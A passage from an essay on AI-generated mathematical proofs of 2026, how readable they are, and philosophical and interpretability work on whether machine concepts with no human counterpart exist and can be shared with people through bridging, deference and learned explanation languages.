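Karingula and Lovett had help from AI with the simplifying. They directed the work and checked the arguments, while a large group of AI agents explored alternative proofs. The two also used ChatGPT to refine the text.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes or no for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods had reduced this to, for example, 2 to the power of 0.4n, but the exponent was still proportional to n. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, it always would be.

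In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. OpenAI also published a Lean version of its proof.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, although with a weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. Szeider also calculated a threshold that OpenAI's paper doesn't give. On any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions), OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility, and no computer could store an input large enough to make it do anything else. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that even improved algorithms of Anthropic's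 type would bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The theorem is true, and Lean correctly accepted the proof. But someone who knew only that a checker had certified a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would expect it to be faster on some problem that a person could write down, and it isn't faster on any such problem. The certificate covers only the formal statement, which does not include running times on real inputs.

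Other researchers soon looked for simpler arguments. By November, *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) had cited the two AI preprints and what Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass called an "elementary refutation."

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that hundreds if not thousands of results depended on the hypothesis. They propose to fall back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they prove equivalent to a weaker form of ETH. Under the weaker form, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a fixed power of n below one, such as n to the power of 0.99. The new algorithms don't come close to that, because their exponent, n/√log n, eventually exceeds every such power. Lean could certify that ETH was false, but choosing a replacement took people who knew what the field used ETH for.

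### A spanning-tree algorithm that its authors checked themselves

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time is proportional to the size of the network. They wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

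Computer scientists had known an optimal algorithm for this problem since 2002, but not how fast it was. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois explain that Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran found it "without knowing what its actual running time is". They could prove only that no algorithm of the same type would be faster by more than a constant factor. People, too, can prove that a method works without knowing everything they want to know about it.

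### How readable the proofs are

Specialists disagree about how hard AI-written proofs are to read, and some of their accounts are favourable. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a limit on how often players who share quantum entanglement can win many copies of a game played at once. Yuen left open a stronger version, which an OpenAI model has now proved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is reportedly a Lean version. Yuen could see on a first look that it begins where the 2016 paper stopped and gets around the limits of the earlier strategy, but still expected to need time to digest it.

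On the day of OpenAI's announcement, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that checked the argument for the Erdős problem and put it into ordinary mathematical language. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted the result, he would have recommended it to the field's leading journal without hesitation. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and had "executed like an amazing mathematician". Bubeck has an interest in the matter, but the article also describes the tools as familiar and only their use on this problem as new, which helps explain how nine experts could translate the proof. The article adds that the result would have been less convincing without the human clean-up.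 Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, wrote that people still had a vital role in "discussing, digesting, and improving this proof".

Physicists have reported a similar division of labour with AI. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), one OpenAI model proposed the answer to a problem in particle physics and another proved it after running for 12 hours. The four physicists on the project then spent a week breaking the solution down, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

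Some mathematicians prefer not to read AI-generated text. The Next Web quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze as saying that he works on his ideas without AI and generally avoids text generated by it. This is a preference about how to work and is weak evidence about how clear AI proofs are, but people will not understand a proof they choose not to read.

Checking proofs has become much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses a rule of thumb that converting one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form a proof assistant can check takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the whole paper would need 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI did the conversion in 17 hours. The comparison is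 loose, because the factor of 20 is a guess and the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many computers may have been running at once. Nobody has reported a comparable drop in the time a person needs to understand 166 pages. When the refutation of ETH arrived, Aaronson wrote that the "endless buffet" of results was continuing while researchers still struggled to digest the earlier ones.

### What mathematicians asked for

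The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, called for action on the problems AI creates for mathematical research. Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding and that publicity about AI results distorts this goal.

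According to The Next Web, the declaration tells policymakers not to believe the hype, because technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. But even accurate publicity can mislead, because solving a famous problem is no longer as reliable a sign of progress. People usually had to understand something new to find a solution, whereas a machine can now produce one before anyone has that understanding, which may come later or not at all.

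Scientists in other fields have the same worry. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, are enthusiastic about AI that does research, but they fear that researchers will generate papers without understanding them and stop developing their own expertise. They want funders, journals and universities to reward understanding instead of volume.

Park points out that other mathematicians could build on the Erdős disproof only because some people had the training to understand it. Park concludes that every new machine-made theorem makes such people more valuable.

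### What this means for the shutdown argument

Mathematicians and AI companies had a use for results without knowing why they were right, which contradicts the stronger reading of premise 3, that people have no use for such results. In the operator's calculation, a Lean certificate raises the probability that a proof is correct to nearly one without anybody having to follow the proof. OpenAI and Anthropic kept running their systems and publishing the results. The weaker reading is better supported, because people did need to know what had been proved. Szeider's check of the Lean statement would have been pointless if that statement had been unreadable.

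There was real demand for explanations, but people did much of the work of producing them. Nine mathematicians translated the Erdős disproof, and two computer scientists from outside Anthropic made the company's 3SUM algorithm intelligible. AI systems did part of this work, as in Karingula and Lovett's simplified proof, because researchers asked them to. A system that produced correct but unreadable proofs could have stayed in use throughout, as long as someone was willing to translate them or use them untranslated.

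A defender of the shutdown argument could reply that readable proofs win more credit, so companies will train their models to write them. They probably will to some extent, since both companies want mathematicians' approval. But models that write less readable proofs would keep running, so this pressure is much weaker than a threat of shutdown. Explanations are also unusually easy to do without in mathematics. A new drug has no equivalent of Lean, and a trial takes years and gives a less certain answer.

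The translators also had the advantage of already knowing most of the concepts they needed, because the Erdős disproof used established number theory and the 3SUM algorithm grew out of a 1982 paper. That advantage may not last. Lean would also accept a proof built on a concept with no human counterpart, and specialists might not know where to begin with it.

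## Machine concepts with no human counterpart, and whether they can be shared

A computer can check a proof that depends on a concept no human has, but nobody can explain the proof until someone learns the concept or finds a substitute for it. No one has yet shown that a trained AI system uses a concept that people cannot learn. The arguments for and against the existence of such concepts are mostly philosophical and mathematical.

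### Two overlapping sets

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* draws two overlapping circles, one for human concepts and one for the concepts that a particular AI system has learned and uses. Machine concepts with no human counterpart lie in the second circle but outside the first. One candidate is whatever led the Go program AlphaGo to its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. If the program was responding to some general pattern on the board, nobody has yet worked out what it was.

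*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this test, "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and some concepts that hunters used 100,000 years ago are probably no longer human concepts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept very broadly, as any property that some function of the machine computes. Examples include "the machine refuses to answer" and "neuron 1383 fires". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a coherent unit of information that the network reuses.

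Even where machine and human concepts overlap, the match is imperfect. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network, later called the "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked fairly well whether text was positive or negative. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* warns that such a name encourages people to assume that the machine's distinction is the same as theirs. If the unit's activation matched a human reader's judgment on 92 reviews out of 100, the other eight would show that the two distinctions differ.

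Pierucci and colleagues use H more narrowly, for the part of M that people can interpret, so their H lies wholly inside M. They call everything else in M xeno-representations, from the Greek word for foreign. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve the term "alien concepts" for a smaller group of machine concepts, those that affect what a system does and that people could not understand even with effort and good explanations. A concept can be outside H today simply because nobody has learned it yet, and it is much harder to show that nobody could ever learn it.

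### Why machine concepts may differ from ours

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, gives three reasons to expect a large region of M outside H. One is that the same things can be classified in many ways. Twenty objects can form more than a million different groups (2²⁰), and people have words for very few of them. People name groups according to their needs and senses, and even human languages differ in the distinctions they make. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers can say "blue" for both. A machine's senses may be quite unlike human ones. An electronic nose registers a smell as changing signals from an array of gas sensors, and a network trained on those signals may learn useful distinctions that no human nose makes.

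The essay's next reason is that unfamiliar concepts may work better. A system trained to predict will adopt whatever improves its predictions, whether or not people would find it natural. New concepts take computing power to develop and sometimes to use, and they aren't always needed. For example, nobody needs quantum mechanics to work out where a cannonball will land. But a good abstraction can also save work, as when a mathematician recognises a new problem as a case of a structure that others have already studied.

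The basic structure of the world may also be unlike the human picture of it. If so, a system that models the world more accurately will move away from that picture.

These pressures should affect some concepts more than others. According to the essay, a more advanced AI probably would not find a better way to tell dogs from other animals than the features people already use. The essay argues that alien concepts are very likely in basic physics and mathematics, where people have often replaced their own. Modern physicists no longer use ancient Greek concepts of matter, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. The essay also predicts that AI will invent concepts for particular tasks, as people invented "pawn" for chess. If this is right, an AI's findings will be hardest to explain in basic theory, where an explanation might be most valuable. The AI proofs of 2026 are some evidence against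 a strong version of this prediction, because specialists could trace several of them to established ideas.

### Why they may converge

According to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the world has features that lead almost any capable learner to similar concepts. One aim of research on this idea, according to the summary *Natural abstractions*, is a theory of how to translate between different collections of concepts. Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from people. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that human groups on different continents, with different languages and customs, formed concepts for the same stable regularities. However, people everywhere have similar bodies and brains, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what a machine would learn.

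Language models also learn from human writing, and companies then train them on human instructions and ratings. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers the view that anyone who learns a language thereby learns the concepts that structure it. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between human and model concepts on similar grounds, but see no reason for it to be complete, since training also favours any other internal distinction that helps the model predict text. The argument from language is weak for AlphaFold, which learned from data about proteins.

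*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues that the remaining gap will probably widen once machines exceed human ability, although it seemed to narrow as they approached it and some people expect it to close as models grow. Superhuman performance alone does not imply a wider gap. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person, yet it uses no concept that people lack. The argument is stronger where people already cannot explain a system's behaviour, as when one meaningless word in a prompt drastically changes a language model's answer.

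In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, researchers could give, for example, 1,000 photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others with the most similar activations in the image model. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then count how many of the ten photographs have their captions on the second list. If the two models' representations were unrelated, the lists would overlap by about 1 per cent by chance.

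*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that earlier studies overestimated some kinds of convergence. Similarity scores can rise just because networks are larger. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the best match also makes a high score more likely by chance. If one network has 30 layers and the other 40, there are 1,200 pairs. After correcting for both effects, the paper still found agreement between models about which items were close neighbours, but little evidence that the overall geometry of their representations was converging. It calls this more limited claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

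Two later papers challenge that conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations from exact distances, much as the London Underground map shows how stations connect but distorts the distances between them. It finds that relations converge across the whole representation as well as among neighbours, while exact distances agree much less. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the earlier correction could have removed the signs of global convergence because of how it treats the best match among layers, and they regard the question as open.

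None of these comparisons shows that the models' concepts are human ones. Pierucci and colleagues observe that two models could independently arrive at the same distinction while people still had no concept for it. Such agreement would make the distinction less likely to be an accident of one training run, and so more worthwhile for people to learn.

### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. At any moment, a network's state is a list of activations, z = (z₁, …, zₘ). Let Z be the set of all possible states. A property is any subset of Z, and a state has the property if it belongs to the subset. For example, the states in which the model is representing Paris form one subset, and a random scatter of states forms another. The set of all properties is the power set of Z, written 𝒫(Z).

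People communicate in finite descriptions, which are strings of symbols. These strings are countable, meaning that one could in principle put them all in a numbered list, starting with the shortest. In an idealised network whose activations can take any value on a continuous scale, the set of possible states, Z, is infinite. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that an infinite set always has uncountably many subsets, too many to include in a numbered list. Each subset of Z corresponds to a property of the network's states, so some of these properties have no finite description.

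To see why, we can number all the descriptions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and pair each with a different state, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. We can then define a new property that applies to each state sₙ exactly when the description dₙ does not. The new property disagrees with every description about at least one state, so no description on the list describes it.

This proves that indescribable properties exist, but not that any trained model uses one. An idealised thermometer's reading also has uncountably many properties, yet nobody thinks a thermometer measures something indescribable. Pierucci and colleagues accept this limit. They count an internal structure as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and is used in the model's computation, and they say only experiments can show whether any representation lies outside H.

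Real networks are also finite, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A network with N possible states has 2ᴺ properties, and each could in principle be described by listing the states that have it, but the description might be very long. Ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 possible states and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ properties. An alphabet of 30 symbols provides fewer than 10¹⁴⁸ strings of up to 100 symbols, so nearly all the properties of even this tiny network have no description that short. But nearly all of them are arbitrary collections of states that would be useless to any network.

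A more direct objection is that any property a trained network uses already has a finite description, because the network computes it. Suppose a unit becomes active for certain inputs and affects the output. The strengths of all the connections leading to that unit, together with the level at which it counts as active, specify exactly which inputs those are. This description may run to billions of numbers, and a reader may learn nothing from it, but it is finite. A real network therefore cannot compute any of the indescribable properties in Cantor's argument. Networks may still use some properties that have no description a person could grasp, but comparing the sizes of infinite sets cannot show whether they do.

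### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside language models, such as truth, sentiment and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of alien life in such a large universe. They attribute the pattern to the usual methods, which look for familiar concepts. For instance, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a chosen property from a network's activations. Training a probe on sentences labelled true or false may reveal a representation of truth, but it will not reveal a concept that the researchers had no label for.

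They propose to search in the opposite order, starting from the model. A candidate xeno-representation would have to meet three conditions.

- Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined range of inputs.
- Changing the structure changes what the model computes or does.
- Attempts to say what the structure means give weak or inconsistent answers, although the structure itself is stable.

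The second condition calls for an intervention. If Y is some measured behaviour, such as how often the model uses a calculator, researchers test whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

Here Z is the candidate's value, and "do" means that the researchers set this value themselves instead of observing it. They also have to make random changes of the same size for comparison, since almost any large disturbance will affect the output. They should then test the candidate on fresh data, because among thousands of patterns a few will seem important by chance.

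Researchers who had done all this could name the representation and predict the effects of altering it. Pierucci and colleagues call this "designation", and it is possible even if no one can interpret the representation.

The paper reports no actual case, only hypothetical examples. In one, words that are far apart in a text are more likely to share a letter, a pattern that is odd but easy to state once someone has noticed it. In another, a machine groups together a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes a legal rule, and a late step that alters a program's result. People might call this "overturned expectations", but the machine's grouping could be more exact than the phrase.

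The third condition is the weakest because it records a failure to interpret something, which may be the interpreters' fault. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, just as 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network represented numbers as angles and combined them using trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. A researcher who had never learned trigonometry could have located the same patterns and measured their effects, but would have had to list them as uninterpretable. Park says of a celebrated episode in this field that only people who knew the necessary mathematics could understand the machine's workings. The proposed tests could therefore identify representations worth studying, but not show that a representation is beyond human understanding.

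### Are some concepts beyond human understanding?

Yampolskiy thinks that some decisions of a superintelligent system must be unexplainable. His argument begins with a trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility. Suppose a bank's neural network uses 100 facts about each mortgage applicant. An explanation that included all 100 facts and every connection in the network would be accurate but useless. An explanation that included only the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but it would leave out 98 others that contributed to the decision. Yampolskiy concludes that no explanation of such a decision can be both completely accurate and comprehensible.

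Useful explanations seldom meet this standard. If a rule based on the two main facts predicts the bank's decision for 95 of 100 applicants, its reader can predict most new decisions correctly and knows how often to expect a mistake. The rule is a poor explanation for the other five applicants, who may have good reason to complain. But its error rate can be measured, and a rule with three or four facts might do better.

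Yampolskiy also treats explanation as a kind of compression. An explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No method can shorten every string of symbols without losing information. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,022 shorter non-empty strings. This limit concerns all possible strings, however, and random ones are the hardest to shorten. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can handle new cases only because it has learned regularities in its training data, and these regularities make compression possible. A network trained on random data can memorise it but has nothing to generalise. An explanation shorter than the network should therefore often exist, though it could still be far too long for anyone to read.

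Another of Yampolskiy's arguments uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system. If decisions are like mathematical statements and explanations are like proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. But a machine bound by the same system would have no explanation either, so the problem would not be one of communicating with humans. Yampolskiy grants that the comparison may not preserve what the decisions are about.

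The argument from human limits is more persuasive. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might use a trillion at once. Yampolskiy says explaining superhuman ideas to people is like telling a five-year-old where babies come from, which usually means leaving out nearly everything. Writing and computers extend human memory, and people can understand a long proof by dividing it into parts. But an idea might depend on so many relations at once that dividing it into parts would lose it. We don't know whether any useful idea is like that.

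Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, which they call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people could understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an artificial intelligence of the relevant kind, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, people could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the idea to the result in computer science that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison is incomplete, because simulating a process is different from understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every multiplication in a neural network by hand and still not know what the network was doing.

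They offer no argument that the conjecture is true and leave open how to define the kind of intelligence it covers. They argue that interpretability research depends on at least the weak form, since the field could not succeed if people could not understand most of what drives a model's behaviour. That is a good reason to investigate the conjecture, but it is not evidence for it.

Human language can grow, as it did when "smartphone" became a word, and this supports the view that machine concepts can be shared. Concepts can also merge. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of ancient Greek astronomers, who for a time had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, both now known to be the planet Venus. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* allows that a long enough description in existing words might convey any concept, but argues that people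 need short new words to combine the concept with others. People can certainly learn some machine concepts, since chess grandmasters have learned a few from a chess program. But growth alone does not guarantee that people will reach every concept, just as a list of even numbers can grow for ever without including an odd one.

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, illustrates the pessimistic view with an analogy, because no human can give an example of something humans could not think of. In one scenario, humans serve ants by sharing what humans have learned. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. Communication can work for years on everyday matters and still fail when it is most needed.

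The analogy assumes much of what it is meant to illustrate, because ants cannot write, ask questions or invent words. Conitzer considers the reply that language and culture may keep extending human understanding, and finds it more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the maximum. But the reply works only if nothing important is permanently beyond human understanding, and Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. The chapter's evidence for a limit is quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century. This evidence is weak if the test of an explanation is whether its reader can judge new cases, because physicists regularly apply quantum theory to new cases without having a comfortable picture of what it means.

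### Bridging

In Cappelen and Dever's example of falling lifespans, the AI system may have found a previously undetected disease, which people then only have to name. The harder case is a cause that no word or combination of words in human language picks out. Translation then fails, because a translation must have the same content as the original, and no human expression does.

Some philosophers would reply that translation is always possible. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson described how someone could work out a completely unknown language by observing its speakers and assuming they are broadly rational. Cappelen and Dever see two problems. An observer might recognise that a system was classifying things intelligently but find no human category that matched its groupings. The method also relies on the speaker having beliefs and desires, which an AI system may lack.

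They suggest two other routes, bridging and integration. In bridging, people look for a concept of their own that is close enough to the machine's or does a similar job. Suppose the lifespan system's factor is present in 200 of 1,000 households. Epidemiologists notice that "damp housing near standing water" covers 170 of these households and 40 others. This substitute matches the machine's classification for 930 households. That might be enough for a mayor deciding which areas to drain, but it wouldn't help the 30 affected households it misses. The substitute could also fail badly in another town, where damp housing near standing water might not coincide with the machine's factor.

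A bridge can also convey part of a content, as a description of a painting conveys some of what it shows. In more difficult cases, people would have to match contents by the role they play. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with the philosophical dispute over whether moral statements describe facts or express attitudes. "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, while "I am in pain" reports it. They have different kinds of content, but a listener who mistakes one for the other will usually respond in the right way.

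Bridging by role is harder with a machine because philosophers have worked out the roles of content by thinking about people. Contents help explain why people act and whether their beliefs are reasonable. Someone would have to find a comparable role in a system that may not act or believe anything. The lifespan system is a fairly easy case, since its output at least sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an AI mapmaker that keeps redesigning its maps until they mix space, time and politics in a single layout. People might not be able to tell even what kind of statement such a map expresses.

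### Integration and the word "gloobish"

With integration, people adopt the machine's content as their own. The simplest way is to coin a word for the content and let the machine determine what the word applies to. Philosophers call this deference, and people do it constantly, as when a patient uses the name of an illness that only doctors can identify. Cappelen and Dever use the invented word "gloobish" to distinguish two forms of deference.

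With semantic deference, the word's meaning includes a reference to the machine. Calling a household "gloobish" means that it has whichever feature the system detects when it flashes a red light. With metasemantic deference, the machine determines what the word means, but the meaning itself doesn't mention the machine. If the feature the system detects is P, "gloobish" means P.

The two versions of "gloobish" differ in the way that "the colour of Anna's front door" differs from "blue". Someone might learn the word "blue" by looking at Anna's blue door, but the word would still apply to blue things if she painted the door red, whereas "the colour of Anna's front door" would then apply to red things. Similarly, if engineers rewired the AI system so that its light flashed for something else, the semantic version of "gloobish" would apply to whatever now made the light flash, while the metasemantic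 version would still mean P.

Semantic deference is easy, because anyone can stipulate a definition. Cappelen and Dever consider it inadequate for most purposes, since it gives people nothing they couldn't get by quoting the machine. They note that an English speaker could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek and still not know what those words mean. An epidemiologist who has learned "gloobish" only by such a definition can't tell whether a new household is gloobish without consulting the machine.

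Yet people may have reason to keep the machine running even if they can apply its word only by relying on it. A town could inspect every building with the system, close those that make its light flash and see whether people live longer. The mayor would know what to do about a gloobish building without knowing what gloobishness is. Switching the system off would remove the town's only way to apply the word, so the town's lack of understanding would be a reason to leave it on, contrary to the shutdown argument.

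Metasemantic deference would let people use a word with the machine's meaning, but they might still be unable to recognise what the word applies to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still meant elm because he deferred to people who could. Someone might likewise mean P by "gloobish" without being able to pick out a gloobish household. To explain the finding, the machine or a human teacher would also have to train people to apply the word to new cases.

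It is also unclear whether people can defer to a machine in this way. Cappelen and Dever suggest that deferring may partly involve respecting someone and believing that they know more, and AI systems may not be suitable objects of respect or have knowledge in the human sense. Even if deference gives words their meaning among people, people may not be able to acquire a machine's meaning by deferring to it.

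### What metasemantics adds

When translation fails, people can still investigate what gives the machine's outputs their meaning, which is the kind of question metasemantics studies. On one well-known theory, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses links today's speakers to the man. Other theories explain meaning by speakers' intentions or a community's conventions.

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) introduces the problem with a story about Lucie, whose mortgage application is rejected by a bank after a neural network gives her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes the number 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her about 150,000 connections between the network's units, but nothing in them shows that the number is about credit. It then tells her that engineers trained the network on millions of old cases until its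 outputs matched the scores that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's political views. The number's meaning therefore seems to depend at least partly on the network's history.

Such facts could help investigators interpret the lifespan system's output. Suppose two conditions fit all the households it has flagged so far, but only one was present in its training data. Several theories of meaning would then favour the view that the output refers to that condition. Investigators would have a reason to choose it even if neither condition had a name.

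Theories of how human language gets its meaning may not apply to a machine's outputs, since a system without intentions cannot mean something by intending it. Cappelen and Dever therefore allow for an alien metasemantics, in which quite different facts determine what the outputs mean. They see the danger of letting any facts at all play this role. In one of their examples, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, and that the position of the rock's quartz crystals gives it this meaning, but Alex needs some reason to think that crystals can give a rock meaning.

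They answer by asking what contents are for, a level of inquiry they call meta-metasemantics. They compare it with recognising a recession in a society that has no money. Unemployment and interest rates would not help, but an observer who knows that a recession is a slowdown in economic growth could look for a decline in barter and disregard irrelevant changes, such as a sudden need for haircuts. Similarly, facts about a machine could give its outputs meaning only if those facts help explain how the outputs do what contents do. For a system that guides an economy, the facts might need to help explain how well the system spots and uses opportunities to guide it.

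If people and machines don't share even these purposes, Cappelen and Dever propose asking a more general question, why those purposes matter, and they see no limit in principle to how often people might have to repeat this step. They are fairly optimistic about today's systems, which people built for human uses and which sort familiar things such as tumours and road signs. But they call much of their discussion exploratory and say that they have "at best scratched the surface". They do not apply the method to a real system or say how to tell whether a bridge has been built correctly. Philosophers still disagree about what gives human words their meaning, so an investigator using metasemantics would first have to choose a theory.

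That choice affects how hard integration would be. If contact with other speakers fixes the meaning of a machine's language, people might acquire its concepts just by interacting with the system in the right way for a while, though Cappelen and Dever do not say what the right way would be. Integration may be impossible if meaning depends on conventions of trust and truthfulness, because an AI system may not be able to take part in them.

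## Training a machine to learn the language in which it explains

Cappelen and Dever leave open how people and a machine would come to share a language in practice. Norelli's thesis addresses the machine's part of this problem, starting with a program that had learned to play a board game extremely well but could not state anything it had learned. Norelli then tries to build a system that learns what the words of an existing language mean and uses them to state its own findings.

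### An Othello program that outputs only scores

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Norelli and Alessandro Panconesi built a program that learned the game by playing about 50,000 games against itself, and described it in *OLIVAW* (2021). Training took 30 days on a free Google cloud service.

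OLIVAW's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move, with higher probabilities for better moves. It also outputs a value between −1 (certain defeat) and +1 (certain victory). A search procedure uses these numbers to explore the most promising continuations, which gives better estimates than the network alone. The network then trains on those estimates, and the cycle repeats.

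The 18th generation of OLIVAW beat the Italian champion, Alessandro Di Mattei, 4–0. The 20th lost 2–1 to a former world champion, Michele Borassi. In the deciding game, Borassi spent more than a third of the available time on one counter-intuitive move. OLIVAW's estimate of its chances dropped sharply, which showed that the move was strong but didn't explain why.

Norelli and Panconesi measured the program's play and could describe some of what it had learned. Early generations treated the corners as crucial, as human beginners do, while later ones gave more weight to the middle of the board. The researchers had to notice this pattern and put it into words themselves, and it is far too vague to help anyone play like OLIVAW. The rest of the program's knowledge, in Norelli's phrase, "remains trapped in the weights of its neural network".

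Top Othello players put up with this limitation. They train and analyse their games with older programs such as Edax, which also only score positions. The scores are useful without explanation, which is further evidence against the stronger reading of premise 3. But like the users of the word "gloobish", the players have to consult the machine again for every new case.

### A string and an interpreter

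Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory Learning*, define what a program like OLIVAW lacks. Let U be a universe, the set of all possible observations. A phenomenon P is a subset of U. A language consists of a finite collection of strings and an interpreter J, which takes an observation x and a string e and returns 1 or 0. The string e explains P in that language if, for every x in U,

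J(x, e) = 1 when x belongs to P, and J(x, e) = 0 when it does not.

A string explains something only to a reader with the right interpreter. Suppose U is the set of whole numbers from 1 to 10 and P is {2, 4, 6, 8, 10}. For an English speaker, the string "even" explains P. Someone who had wrongly learned that "even" means "divisible by three" would read the same string and misjudge six of the ten numbers.

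This definition doesn't require an explanation to identify causes. In the example of falling lifespans, a rule that picked out exactly the affected households would count as an explanation even if it gave no clue to what was killing people. The definition is also stricter than everyday usage, because one wrong verdict anywhere in U disqualifies the string.

Norelli and colleagues distinguish two tasks. One is the communication problem, in which the learner receives an explanation of a new phenomenon in a language it cannot read. It also has explanations of other phenomena in that language, each paired with a set of labelled observations. It must use these to work out an interpreter and apply it to the new explanation, as someone might decipher hieroglyphic captions by comparing them with the pictures.

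In the scientist problem, the learner has the same collection of explained examples and only a few observations of a new phenomenon, and has to find the string that explains it. This is possible because the problem guarantees that the language contains an explanation and that the observations rule out every other phenomenon the language can explain.

Earlier work on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a set of examples, usually relied on a hand-written interpreter. Norelli and colleagues object that the symbols such a system produces make sense only to the interpreter's designer. They wanted the machine to learn from examples how the words apply to cases instead.

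### The Odeen game

They tested the idea in Odeen, a simplified version of the board game Zendo, in which players try to guess a secret rule. An Odeen structure is a row of six positions. Each position is empty or holds a red or blue piece, which can be a block, a pyramid pointing up or a pyramid pointing down. That makes seven possibilities per position and 7⁶ = 117,649 structures. A small grammar combines words such as "at least", "touching" and "pyramid" into 24,794 rules, and each rule sorts the structures into those that fit it and those that don't.

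One of the rules is "zero blue touching red pyramid", which means that no blue piece may be next to a red pyramid. In the table below, A is a red pyramid pointing up, V is one pointing down, B is a red block, b is a blue block and a dot is an empty position. The last column shows the results of applying a similar but wrong rule, "zero blue touching red".

| Structure | Is a blue piece next to a red pyramid? | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
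|---|---|---|---|
| A . b . . B | No | Fits | Fits |
| A b . . . . | Yes | Does not fit | Does not fit |
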